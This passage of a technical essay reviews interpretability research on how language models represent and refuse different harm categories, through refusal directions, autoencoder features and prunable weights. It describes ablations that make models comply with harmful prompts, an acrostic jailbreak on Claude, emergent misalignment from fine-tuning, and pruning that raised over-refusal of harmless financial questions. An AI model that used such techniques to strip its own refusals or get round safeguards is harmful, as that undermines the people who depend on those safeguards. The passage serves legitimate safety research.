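Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the representation of the other unchanged throughout the model's layers, even when non-linear effects are included. They report finding refusal directions that meet this standard. The two coordinates in the first example would also meet it, because removing one leaves the other at 2, yet both feed the same decision. To find out whether the hate and weapons directions have separate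 effects, researchers also have to measure how intervening on each direction changes the model's responses to each kind of request.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues did something similar in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen families with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice and two general sets of unsafe requests. Four concern requests that a model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks or treat it as a person. The last is mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

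In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Ten of the 11 were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts, and a shared baseline can produce values like these even if the different refusals have nothing in common.

The directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics had much higher cosines with one another, from 0.81 to 0.92, but only about 0.4 with the direction for incomplete requests. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are fairly consistent across risk categories, since most of the low cosines involve requests that models decline for reasons other than harm.

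The remaining differences between the harm directions are too large to be sampling error, but the kind of harm may not explain all of them. The directions for the two general sets of unsafe requests, which come from different benchmarks, had a cosine similarity of only 0.66, so the choice of dataset can change a direction more than switching from hate to crime does.

### The same trade-off at different strengths

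Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and tested them on the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unsteered model had refused half of each group. At the highest steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob, raising correct refusals and over-refusals together.

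At that strength the results could hardly differ, because the model was refusing almost everything. The results at lower strengths are more informative:

| Direction in Gemma 2 9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Inappropriate topics | 30 | 99% | 60% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
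| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |

The three harm directions had nearly the same effect. The direction for treating the model as a person had a weaker effect, but doubling its strength gave about the same result as the hate direction. A single refusal score could explain this. If the model refuses when the score w·x exceeds a threshold, where x is the activation vector, then adding a direction v at strength α raises the score by α(w·v). A direction with half the overlap with w would therefore need twice the strength to have the same effect.

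These results support a shared route to refusal, but they can't rule out smaller effects specific to each category. The test set mixed all the harmful prompts together, so the totals could have been the same even if the hate direction increased refusals more for hate speech requests than for weapons requests.

The directions had clearer effects on the wording of refusals. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given in 25 replies per direction. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand in 76% of refusals. When the prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, the first direction led Gemma to explain that it was an AI without feelings, and the second led it to ask for more context.

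In all three models, the directions for hate, crime and inappropriate topics mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. Refusals of harmful requests therefore differ in style from refusals of other requests, but the results don't show that each harm category has its own style. The difference was more reliable in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for treating the model as a person also produced safety refusals most often.

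### Removing a direction

Ablation gave less uniform results. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, it no longer refused any of the test requests about hate, crime or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34 to 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or treated it as a person. Most of the other two models' refusal rates for these categories were also between about 30 and 50%, but their rates for incomplete requests were only 11% and 15%. Joad and colleagues had selected only requests that Gemma refused before the ablation, so the other models' rates aren't drops from 100%. Gemma's results are still good evidence that refusals unrelated to safety depend partly on something other than the safety direction.

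Removing directions from individual categories produced larger differences than steering did. The test here was the share of refusals, across all 11 kinds of request, that disappeared:

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |

In Gemma, these two directions have a cosine of 0.92, and steering along them gave almost identical results. Such similar directions can differ under ablation because ablation removes only the part of the refusal signal that lies along the direction. If a request has a signal of size s along w, and v has a cosine of c with w, the signal that remains after ablating v is

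s(1 − c²)

Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with w leaves 64% of the signal along w, while removing one with a cosine of 0.85 leaves only 28%. These two directions can still have a cosine of 0.92 with each other. Steering experiments don't show the difference because researchers can increase the steering strength until even a poorly aligned direction works.

The crime direction may be closer to the shared refusal signal because its prompts are more varied. They come from 19 of the benchmark's fine-grained categories, while the hate speech prompts come from five. Averaging over more varied prompts cancels more of what is specific to each prompt. If this explanation is right, hate and crime could share a refusal mechanism despite the gap in the table.

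Directions built from plain mixtures of all 11 kinds of harm removed an average of 35 to 46% of refusals over five random draws, with large differences between draws in some models. The main text reports 70 to 87% for such a mixture, which would be strong evidence for a shared component, but the appendix gives those figures for other selections of prompts. A shared component probably exists, but its measured effect depends heavily on the prompts researchers use to find it.

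### Shared features and changes of topic

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why the directions behave alike. These auxiliary networks break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In three layers of Gemma, the researchers ranked 16,384 features for each of 11 kinds of refusal, by how much more often each feature fired on refused prompts than on answered ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were shared by all 11 kinds. They call these shared features a reusable core, alongside a smaller set of features specific to certain topics or styles.

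That overlap may exaggerate how much the refusals share. Khindkar and Povarova used a layer-20 autoencoder on the same model that also has about 16,000 features, of which only about 91 are active per token. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that rarely or never fire on these prompts. If such features fill the ends of the lists in the same order, the lists will overlap even if the informative features differ. The ten highest-ranked features are better evidence. Some recur across the datasets, while others are specific to hate speech or crime.

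The directions could also differ by topic instead of by the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt that a model should decline, and found that each refusal category covered many topics. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories. Each direction is therefore unlikely to represent a single topic, but the average mix of topics may still differ between categories.

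In a second check, they rewrote the prompts used to derive a direction, keeping the subject but changing the reason for refusing. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had smaller effects or none. For example, turning requests for unsupported formats into safety requests raised safety refusals from 26 to 30, which could be chance. The check provides some evidence that the directions track the reason for refusing. It doesn't show whether they distinguish hate from crime, because none of the rewrites changed one kind of harm into another.

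### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova found a more selective effect in Gemma 2 9B, using the harmful requests and system-prompt questions whose directions had a cosine of 0.25. At layer 20 they switched off the 250 autoencoder features most associated with one type of prompt and measured refusals of both types:

| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
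|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Switching off random features had no such effect. However, the drop to 35% mostly reflects Gemma replacing formal refusals with softer ways of avoiding the question. The 35% figure came from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the replies, only 10% were neither refusals nor deflections.

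The selectivity also depended on the layer. At layer 31, switching off the harm features made Gemma more compliant with both types of prompt, by 0.75 points for harmful requests and 0.65 for questions about itself, on a scale of 0 to 5. Khindkar and Povarova favour the explanation that two separate circuits produce the refusals, and suggest that the late layers encode the language of refusal. The result at layer 31 fits equally well with two separate signals that feed into a shared refusal process.

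They also added the harm direction to prompts that asked about the model. Gemma still refused most of them but gave different reasons. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, it normally introduced itself as an AI assistant, but with the direction added, it declined to provide information that could harm others. Terms such as "dangerous", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. Part of the increase comes from a switch to stock refusal phrases, which the list of counted terms includes.

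The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The test sets were as small as the fitting sets. Khindkar and Povarova measured these vocabulary changes on ten prompts and used 20 prompts per category for the judged replies. A few unusual prompts could change the percentages a lot, although all ten prompts about the model showed harm-related vocabulary at the highest strength.

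### Steering hate, sexual content and self-harm separately

Questions about a system prompt are not a harm category, so that contrast can't show whether hate and weapons have separate effects. A small experiment in a forum post, *experiments on refusal shape in llms*, is more relevant. Ablating a refusal direction from safety-related prompts made a model accept harmful prompts, but it still rejected harmful prompts from a policy-related category. The researchers had no plausible explanation. They then tested weapons, cybercrime, self-harm, privacy breaches and fraud, with only 20 harmful prompts for each. A related post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, warns that geometrically distinct components may not have distinct causes.

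Researchers who want to make models safer have done larger studies of harm categories. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) computes one vector per category by subtracting the average activation of unsafe text from that of safe text. Adding the vector is meant to move the model towards a safe answer on the same topic, without an outright refusal.

In Llama 3 8B, a base model, the method reduced unsafe replies to zero in all three CatQA categories tested, from 87.5% for adult content, 92.5% for hate, harassment and violence, and 80% for physical harm. These are the best results from several settings. When the safe examples matched the harmful ones by category, coherence scores also fell by roughly one point in each category, on a scale of about 0 to 4, so some replies may have counted as safe because they made little sense.

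Using general Alpaca prompts as the safe examples also reduced unsafe replies to zero, and the replies were more coherent, so this effect didn't require precise matching to a category. Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with one pooled across categories or try the hate vector on adult content, so their results show that category directions can work, but not that a model needs a different one for each category.

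### How much does category information add?

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that SafeSteer lacks. Its method, CAM-Steer, uses seven BeaverTails categories: hate, drugs (which includes weapons), financial crime, privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence. For each category, it stores the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts and the direction from unsafe to safe.

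When a new prompt arrives, CAM-Steer measures which average the activation is closer to, using the same difference of cosine similarities as Zhao and colleagues. It converts this difference into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each category, then combines the seven directions in proportion to their scores. A request to steal someone's identity might score 0.8 for privacy and 0.4 for financial crime, in which case the privacy direction gets twice the weight. Finally, the method rotates the activation h towards the combined direction d:

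h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · d)

Here ĥ is h scaled to length one. Since d also has length one and is perpendicular to ĥ, the rotation leaves the length of h unchanged. The angle θ grows with the risk, and h stays the same when no risk is detected.

GPT-4.1-mini judged 92.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful prompts safe with CAM-Steer, compared with 72.4% without steering. The best competing method, contrastive activation addition, reached 87.1%. It adds a difference in means to the activations, but Wang, Huang and colleagues don't specify whether they used one direction for all categories or a separate one for each. The two methods also intervene differently, so the 5.6-point gap doesn't show how much category information helps. Contrastive activation addition, the simpler method, also made Llama refuse more harmless requests.

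Versions of CAM-Steer with parts replaced provide a better comparison. One version uses one risk detector and one direction for all the categories. Another keeps the seven detectors but weights all seven directions equally, so the combined direction hardly depends on the kind of harm.

| Share of replies judged safe | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.4% | 72.4% | 94.4% |
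| One detector, one direction | 88.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Seven detectors, equal weights | 91.9% | 90.1% | 96.2% |
| Seven detectors, highest-risk direction only | 93.1% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
| Full CAM-Steer | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |

The full method scores 1.3 to 5.8 points higher than the pooled version, which uses a single detector and direction. The pooled version achieves about three quarters of the total improvement in Llama but only about a fifth in Qwen. The version with equal weights falls only 1.3 to 2.6 points short of the full method, so some of the benefit comes from detecting risk and setting the strength. In Gemma, 1.3 points is about 18 of 1,400 replies. The pooled version also uses the full method's settings, so tuning it separately might narrow the gap.

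Other choices can matter more than the categories. Replacing the rotation with simple addition lowered Llama's score by 9.2 points, almost twice the drop from pooling the categories. Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested a version of SafeSteer that received the correct category label for every prompt. It reached 81.8% in Llama, less than the pooled version of CAM-Steer, which received no labels.

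Category information may help most with hate and privacy. In Qwen, the full method raised the share of safe replies by 16 points for hate and 14 for privacy, but by only 6.5 for financial crime and 5.5 for violence. All four started between 80 and 83%. Hate and privacy also had the largest gains in Gemma. Pace and colleagues found that these categories lay outside the main cluster in OLMo, so a pooled direction might fit them poorly. But the results for the pooled version are averages over all categories, so we can't use them to confirm this.

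In Llama, the advantage over contrastive activation addition was smaller on prompts that combine several harms, at 1.8 points, even though these prompts should benefit most from category information. Wang, Huang and colleagues describe a request that combined self-harm and violence, for which some steering methods led Llama to offer crisis support and then give dangerous information. They interpret this as suppressing one harm but not the other. But Llama gave only crisis support without steering, so the steering may have made a safe response unsafe.

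They also tested Qwen on seven categories that they had not used to build the directions, including animal abuse and terrorism. Steering increased safe replies from 94.1% to 95.6%, which eliminated about a quarter of the unsafe ones, compared with more than half on the original seven categories. This partial transfer to new kinds of harm is what one would expect if the directions share a component. The effect may be weaker because the new categories need their own directions, or because the detectors often missed the risk and left the activations unchanged.

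## Whether internal features follow policy categories

CAM-Steer, like most methods that compare harm categories, starts from a list of categories and computes a direction for each. It would return a hate direction and a privacy direction even if the model divided harmful requests quite differently. Sparse autoencoders learn features without category labels, so researchers can first find the features that matter for refusal and then check whether they match a policy's categories.

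### Refusal features in Llama and Gemma

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for the features that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B need in order to refuse. They collected the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction identified in 2024, then discarded those whose removal hardly changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals often do. Removing the remaining features made Llama answer about 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma 33%. Removing the same number of random active features had almost no effect.

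Prakash and colleagues grouped the 110 features in Llama's set by hand, using short descriptions that a language model had written from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The groups included punctuation (22 features), harm, violence and safety (seven), and sexual themes (seven), while 59 features fitted no group. Of the five recurring policy categories, only sexual content got its own group. A second search, for features that interact with the first set, added many about law and a few about immigration or indigenous rights. Those are closer to the subject matter of hate speech, but they aren't about hate.

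Prakash and colleagues mapped Llama's features to the five types of unsafe request in CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. The types are offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations and copyright violations. Most of the features fired on dangerous or sensitive topics, and often on one or more of the other types as well.

This is weak evidence that Llama's features ignore the categories, because the criterion was very loose. A feature seems to have counted as responding to a category if it fired on even one of that category's prompts. CoCoNot has 2,586 unsafe prompts, or about 500 per category if evenly spread. A feature that fires on a random 1% of prompts would then have a 99% chance of firing at least once in any given category, and a 97% chance of firing in all five. Random features did behave much like this. Of the 23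 that fired on at least one category, 15 fired on all five.

Three annotators also labelled 70 features, 40 from the refusal set and 30 chosen at random. They saw each feature's description and the examples that activated it most strongly, then chose the categories that applied or "None". The majority's labels agreed with the activation-based labels only 13.4% of the time, even with credit for partial matches. Prakash and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder would learn finer features that people find easier to label. But the two sets of labels also measured different things, because the annotators saw only the strongest activations and the activation-based labels included weak ones. For example, a punctuation feature can fire on prompts from all five categories, yet an annotator would reasonably choose "None". The low agreement is therefore mostly a reason not to name a feature after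 the prompts on which it fires, and Llama may still have features for particular kinds of harm.

Looking only at active features can also miss some that affect refusal. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features were inactive on prompts whose refusal depended on them, apparently because they become active only when researchers remove other features.

### Ten safety features in Gemma

Swain and Dutta (October 2026) studied inactive features in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. They call a feature suppressed if the input would activate it but other active features hold it down. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but break down an MLP's computation instead of a single activation. To measure how much refusal depends on a feature, they switched it off while the model responded to harmful prompts it had previously refused, and counted how many refusals turned into harmful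 answers.

For ten features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 3.0 Flash compared the responses before and after each feature was removed and described what the affected prompts had in common. Because these labels reflect what changes when a feature is missing, they are more informative about its role than a list of the prompts that activate it.

| What the affected prompts have in common | How specific | Refusals lost |
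|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | High | 85% |
| Short, direct commands to do something harmful | Very high | 82% |
| Instructions for crimes such as phishing, ransomware and drug manufacture | High | 79% |
| Covert or coordinated campaigns, including hacking and disinformation | High | 71% |
| Sharing or spreading harmful content | High | 66% |
| Almost every kind of harmful content | Low | 64% |
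| Political disinformation and defamation | Moderate | 58% |
| Manipulation and deception, often in a creative framing | Moderate | 56% |
| Systemic fraud and institutional harm | Low | 53% |
| Almost every kind of harm | Very low | 49% |

Swain and Dutta conclude that the features divide harm by what the user wants done (creating, distributing or disclosing something), by how the request is framed, and by the type of content. These divisions don't match policy categories. Requests for ransomware fall under the crime feature and cyber-espionage under the campaign feature, while a command to share hacking tools is among the examples for direct commands. Hate speech falls under both the distribution feature and the broad feature for harmful content, and none of the ten features is specific to it. The two broadest features resemble the core of shared refusal features that Joad and colleagues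 reported in a larger Gemma model.

Ten features are a tiny sample of the 2,301 active on these prompts, so a feature for hate speech could easily exist among the rest. The ranking is also unstable. In a separate ablation run, switching off the direct-command feature removed 65% of refusals instead of 82%, about the same as switching off the broad content feature. This weakens Swain and Dutta's claim that the most specialised features matter most because no other features duplicate them.

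The biggest problem is that this Gemma model is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to refuse. Swain and Dutta say that it refuses by deflecting or echoing the prompt. In one of their examples, it continued a command to share pirated software with sentences about a company accused of spying on its users. With the direct-command feature turned off, the company was instead accused of selling fake software. Neither continuation would help anyone pirate software. Nearly all the prompts affected by the distribution feature begin with "share" or "spread", so in a model that only continues text, that feature may respond to the opening verb and have little to do with harm.

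Swain and Dutta's examples from Qwen3 8B, a chat model that gives real refusals, fit policy categories better. They label three of its features by subject: cryptocurrency phishing, malware development and fake charities. With the malware feature turned off, Qwen complied with a request it had previously refused, which was for software to steal classified information. However, they chose the examples with the largest change in behaviour, and one example per feature can't show how wide a range of requests the feature covers.

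### Specific harms that feed a general feature

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found features for specific kinds of harm and for harmful requests in general in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. They used a transcoder that spans several layers to trace which features activate which others. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These then activate a cluster of features for harmful requests in general, which makes the model more likely to start its response with "I", as Claude's refusals usually do.

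The researchers also looked at connections that don't depend on a particular prompt. Working backwards from a general harmful-request feature, they found features for specific harms, such as backdoors in computer systems. The specific features mostly fire on ordinary pretraining-style text, while the general ones typically fire in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data also contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggested that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to a new, general feature. This would fit OLMo 3, where privacy and hate speech moved closer to general harm during instruction tuning.

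One of their experiments also separates a dangerous topic from a harmful request. In a jailbreak prompt, the user asked Claude to put together the first letters of several words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word and started giving instructions before it refused. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB", the general harmful-request features became active and Claude could refuse at once. Activating features for the word "bomb" in more general contexts raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. So the general harmful-request features seem to depend on Claude recognising a kind of request, not just a dangerous topic.

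This is the clearest evidence that a chat model has both category-specific and general harm features, but the features match policy categories unevenly. The features for dangerous weapon requests correspond closely to a weapons category, whereas the backdoor feature is much narrower than "cyber". The general stage involves several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals across 200 varied harmful prompts and fell into loose groups. The researchers acknowledge that they present cases where their method worked, and that it often doesn't.

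A feature can also cover content that readers wouldn't expect from its name. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on whether a model refused a prompt about hugging.

### Clusters held together by a mechanism

A category can be real without having a single feature of its own. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a grouping a natural kind, meaning one that reflects how the world is organised and not just how people classify it. Many biological groupings have unclear boundaries and no property that every member shares, which raises the suspicion that they are conventions.

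The philosopher Richard Boyd answered this with his theory of homeostatic property clusters, reviewed in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021). On this theory, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. In measles, for example, fever, cough and rash occur together because one virus causes all three, so a doctor can predict the rash from the earlier symptoms even though patients vary.

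If mechanisms define kinds, scientists should revise their categories as they learn about mechanisms. They should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turns out to have two separate mechanisms, and merge major and minor depression if the two turn out to share one. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that this procedure is less objective than it looks, because people's purposes partly determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems, all of which arise for language models.

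Whether two kinds of harm share a mechanism depends partly on where a researcher draws the mechanism's boundary. Suppose Claude uses the same general harmful-request features to refuse hateful requests and requests for bombs. Hate and weapons have different mechanisms if the one for hate starts with features about ethnic groups and insults, but the same mechanism if it starts with the general features. A researcher interested in how models write harmful text might include the weights that produce it, which different types of harm partly share. The choice of boundary doesn't change the connections between the features.

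Researchers also have to choose how much detail to include. In a coarse description, every refusal in Claude might follow the same pattern, from a specific harm to general harm to "I", even though hardly any two requests activate exactly the same features. In feature studies, researchers make this choice before they begin, when they decide how many features to train. Swain and Dutta's transcoders had 16,384 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B and 163,840 for Qwen3 8B, so it isn't surprising that the Qwen labels are narrower. Chance also affects which features appear. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A list of features therefore depends partly on the tool and can't be treated as a list of the distinctions the model itself makes.

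The third problem is that mechanisms and clusters don't always match one to one. Different causes can produce the same symptoms, and in tertiary syphilis the same cause produces different symptoms in different patients. If Swain and Dutta's labels are right, Gemma uses at least two features for hateful requests, and it also uses each of them for other kinds of harm.

Classification can depend on people's interests without being arbitrary. Boyd himself accepted that kinds depend partly on interests, and Onishi and Serpico note that many philosophers think such kinds can still be real. Once a researcher has asked a specific question, such as which requests a model stops refusing when a certain feature is removed, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

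### Is hate speech a kind in the model?

On Boyd's theory, hate speech would be a kind in a model if hateful requests shared a cluster of effects and some mechanism explained why. For instance, they might produce similar activations and refusals, and training on some of them might change how the model handles the rest.

The best argument that hate is a single kind starts from the premise that several features don't imply several kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, points out that nobody stopped treating mice as a kind after learning that a mouse contains countless separate mechanisms. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, but they do the same job, so they are two mechanisms of one kind. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* similarly argues that two types of neuron can belong to one cognitive kind if they perform the same function.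 In the same way, several features could all serve the single function of recognising hate.

There is also some evidence of a stable cluster around hate. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found hate the easiest of ten categories to identify. Park and colleagues' direction for hate, harassment and violence still strongly affected judgments of harm after its general component was removed. A direction that represented only a topic should not have that effect. But their category includes more than hate, so the effect may come from a broader cluster of hostility towards people.

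The best opposing argument uses Craver's account of when splitting a kind is justified. His example is memory. After surgery on his hippocampus, the patient H. M. could no longer form new memories of facts and events, but he could still learn skills. The two kinds of memory can fail separately, and they also differ in what triggers them, what they are for and how they develop. Craver holds that separate failure doesn't justify splitting a kind without such further differences, so he splits memory but treats kidneys as one kind.

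Gemma's distribution feature seems to meet at least part of this condition. The model's handling of requests to spread things depends on it, whether they involve pirated software, drug information or hate speech. If the model works this way, it handles a request to circulate a racist pamphlet more like a request to circulate pirated software than like a request to write the pamphlet. The policy category "hate speech" would then cover requests that the model handles in different ways. Policies and datasets also define hate speech differently, so it would be unclear which definition the model was supposed to match.

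The case for splitting is the clearer of the two, but it relies on features from a base model that doesn't really refuse, with labels from a language model. Researchers could test it in a chat model by switching off one feature at a time and making four kinds of request: to write hateful material, to spread it, to write weapons instructions, and to spread them. If the model treats hate as a single category, switching off some features should affect both kinds of hateful request but not the weapons requests. If the model divides harm by act, switching off the distribution feature should affect both kinds of request to spread material but neither kind of request to write it.

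The same model could show both patterns, through different features. Craver's point about interests would then apply directly, since either way of grouping requests would follow real causes in the model. Someone building a hate speech filter would have good reason to group requests by whom they attack, while someone trying to stop a model from distributing harmful files would group them by act.

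## Weights shared by harmful answers of different types

Most of the features and directions in the earlier experiments concern how a model reads a request and whether it refuses, but different kinds of harm may be less distinct when a jailbroken model writes its answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights that chat models need to write harmful answers. The weights they selected using one kind of harmful answer also mattered for the other kinds, which is the strongest evidence so far that a model handles different harms together. A later version of the study drops "unified" from its title, and several of the results show limits to this overlap.

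### Choosing the weights

Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful AdvBench requests. They then estimated how much each weight contributes to those answers, starting from the loss, which is high when the model gives an answer a low probability:

L = −log p(answer | request)

Each weight W gets the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 has a score I of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore help produce harmful answers. Pruning methods usually ignore the sign, but it matters here because weights with positive scores make harmful answers less likely, so deleting them makes the model more harmful.

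Some weights that promote harmful answers also help produce harmless ones, for instance by keeping sentences grammatical. To spare these, Orgad and colleagues scored all the weights again on harmless Alpaca instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and took the most important ones off the list. They then pruned the weights still on the list by setting them to zero. The pruned weights came from all parts of the network and made up about 0.0005% of its parameters, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

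The scores are estimates that treat each weight in isolation. To test whether harmful answers depend on the whole set, Orgad and colleagues deleted it from Llama 3.1 8B and from the chat versions of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They took test requests from another benchmark, HEx-PHI, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The models normally refuse such requests, so the researchers used several jailbreaks. An automatic classifier, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving low scores to answers that complied but contained nothing useful.

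### What pruning removes

Pruning lowered Llama's average harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 under one jailbreak. It had less effect under a stronger attack that also disabled refusal, where Llama's score on HEx-PHI fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the harmful ability remained. Under the same attack, the pruned Qwen 14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen 32B scored 0.46.

Results with the same strong attack were much better on AdvBench requests that Orgad and colleagues had held back. The best settings removed 92 to 97% of the harmfulness score in the three models and lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most 10 percentage points. The two tests used different settings, but the similarity between the held-back requests and those used to choose the weights probably explains some of the gap.

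The controls show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights on the list reduced harmfulness less than deleting the top ones. When Orgad and colleagues applied the method to weights for answering trivia questions, harmful ability fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so the method can't isolate every ability.

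A pruned model often produces incoherent text instead of a safer answer. When asked how to poison someone's food, a pruned Qwen model that could no longer refuse repeated the letter "I". In a talk about the work, Orgad (2026) said that the models become incoherent only on harmful requests. This incoherence makes it harder to tell what the deleted weights do. They may do something specific to harmful content, or the model may need them to write any coherent answer to the kind of request it normally refuses.

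### From malware to hate speech

To test whether different harms share weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using prompts from one category and measured harmful answers in another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both. For instance, when the test category was privacy, they did not use requests for malware that steals personal data to select the malware weights. They also checked the test prompts by hand.

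Harmful answers became substantially less harmful in every pair of categories tested. In Llama, weights chosen from malware answers also reduced harmful answers about adult content, hate speech and physical harm. Malware and hate speech have little subject matter in common, so a shared topic is an unlikely explanation.

Orgad explained in the talk that the test omits some pairs because they had too few prompts left after the exclusions. She also said that the effect looked strongest in Qwen 14B because that model produced only gibberish in response to harmful requests, whereas the 32B model stayed more coherent and so scored slightly higher. The size of the reduction is a poor measure of how much two categories share, because a model that produces gibberish in response to every sensitive request will show perfect transfer.

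Orgad and colleagues also compared the sets of weights directly, using the Jaccard index. For two sets A and B, this is the number of weights in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of 40,000 weights share 10,000, the index is 10,000 / 70,000, or about 0.14. That would be far above chance, since two random sets of this size from 8 billion weights would share less than one weight on average. In all three models, the sets for different harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia questions, with which they shared almost no weights.

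Trivia is an easy comparison, though, because harmful answers in AdvBench are often long, step-by-step instructions, while answers to trivia questions are short facts. Two sets of long instructions might share weights because of their form rather than their harmfulness. Removing the weights that matter for Alpaca reduces this problem, since Alpaca also contains instructions. A better control would use harmless answers on similar subjects, such as advice on protecting a computer from malware.

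The results for financial advice suggest that this control would matter. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless financial questions, which are close in subject to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading. Before pruning, Llama refused 2.3% of them and gave a long answer to 86.4%. After pruning, it refused 70.1% and gave a long answer to 12.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but the 14B model apologised in 73% of its replies and the 32B model in 46%, though neither had apologised before pruning. The shared weights therefore affect answers to legitimate questions on sensitive subjects as well as answers to harmful ones.

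Standard benchmarks show less damage. Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and its average score on a set of other language tasks fell from 63% to 58%. Pruning can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights weakened this ability more than pruning the top-ranked ones.

### Harmful answers to harmless questions

In the talk, someone asked Orgad whether the deleted weights might serve a more general purpose, such as answering the user's question or finishing an answer the model has started. The pruned models still answer ordinary questions, so the purpose can't be that general. But every answer used to choose the weights was a reply to a harmful request, so the weights might matter more for complying with such requests than for producing harmful content itself.

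Experiments on emergent misalignment are useful here because they involve harmful answers to harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the effect of training on one kind of unsafe answer spreads to other kinds through a shared refusal signal. Orgad and colleagues propose that it spreads through shared weights for producing harmful content. For each of three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, they pruned the weights that produce the advice and then fine-tuned the model on it.

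The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as well as unpruned ones did, but their bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. In most conditions, pruning weights chosen using a different kind of bad advice reduced this spread about as much. This supports the idea that misbehaviour in one area spreads through weights that several areas share.

However, the weights chosen from AdvBench answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. A model therefore seems to use largely different weights for helping someone build malware and for telling an innocent user to take a foolish financial risk. Each group of weights serves several subjects, but the two are not a single mechanism for all harmful answers.

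### Recognising harm after pruning

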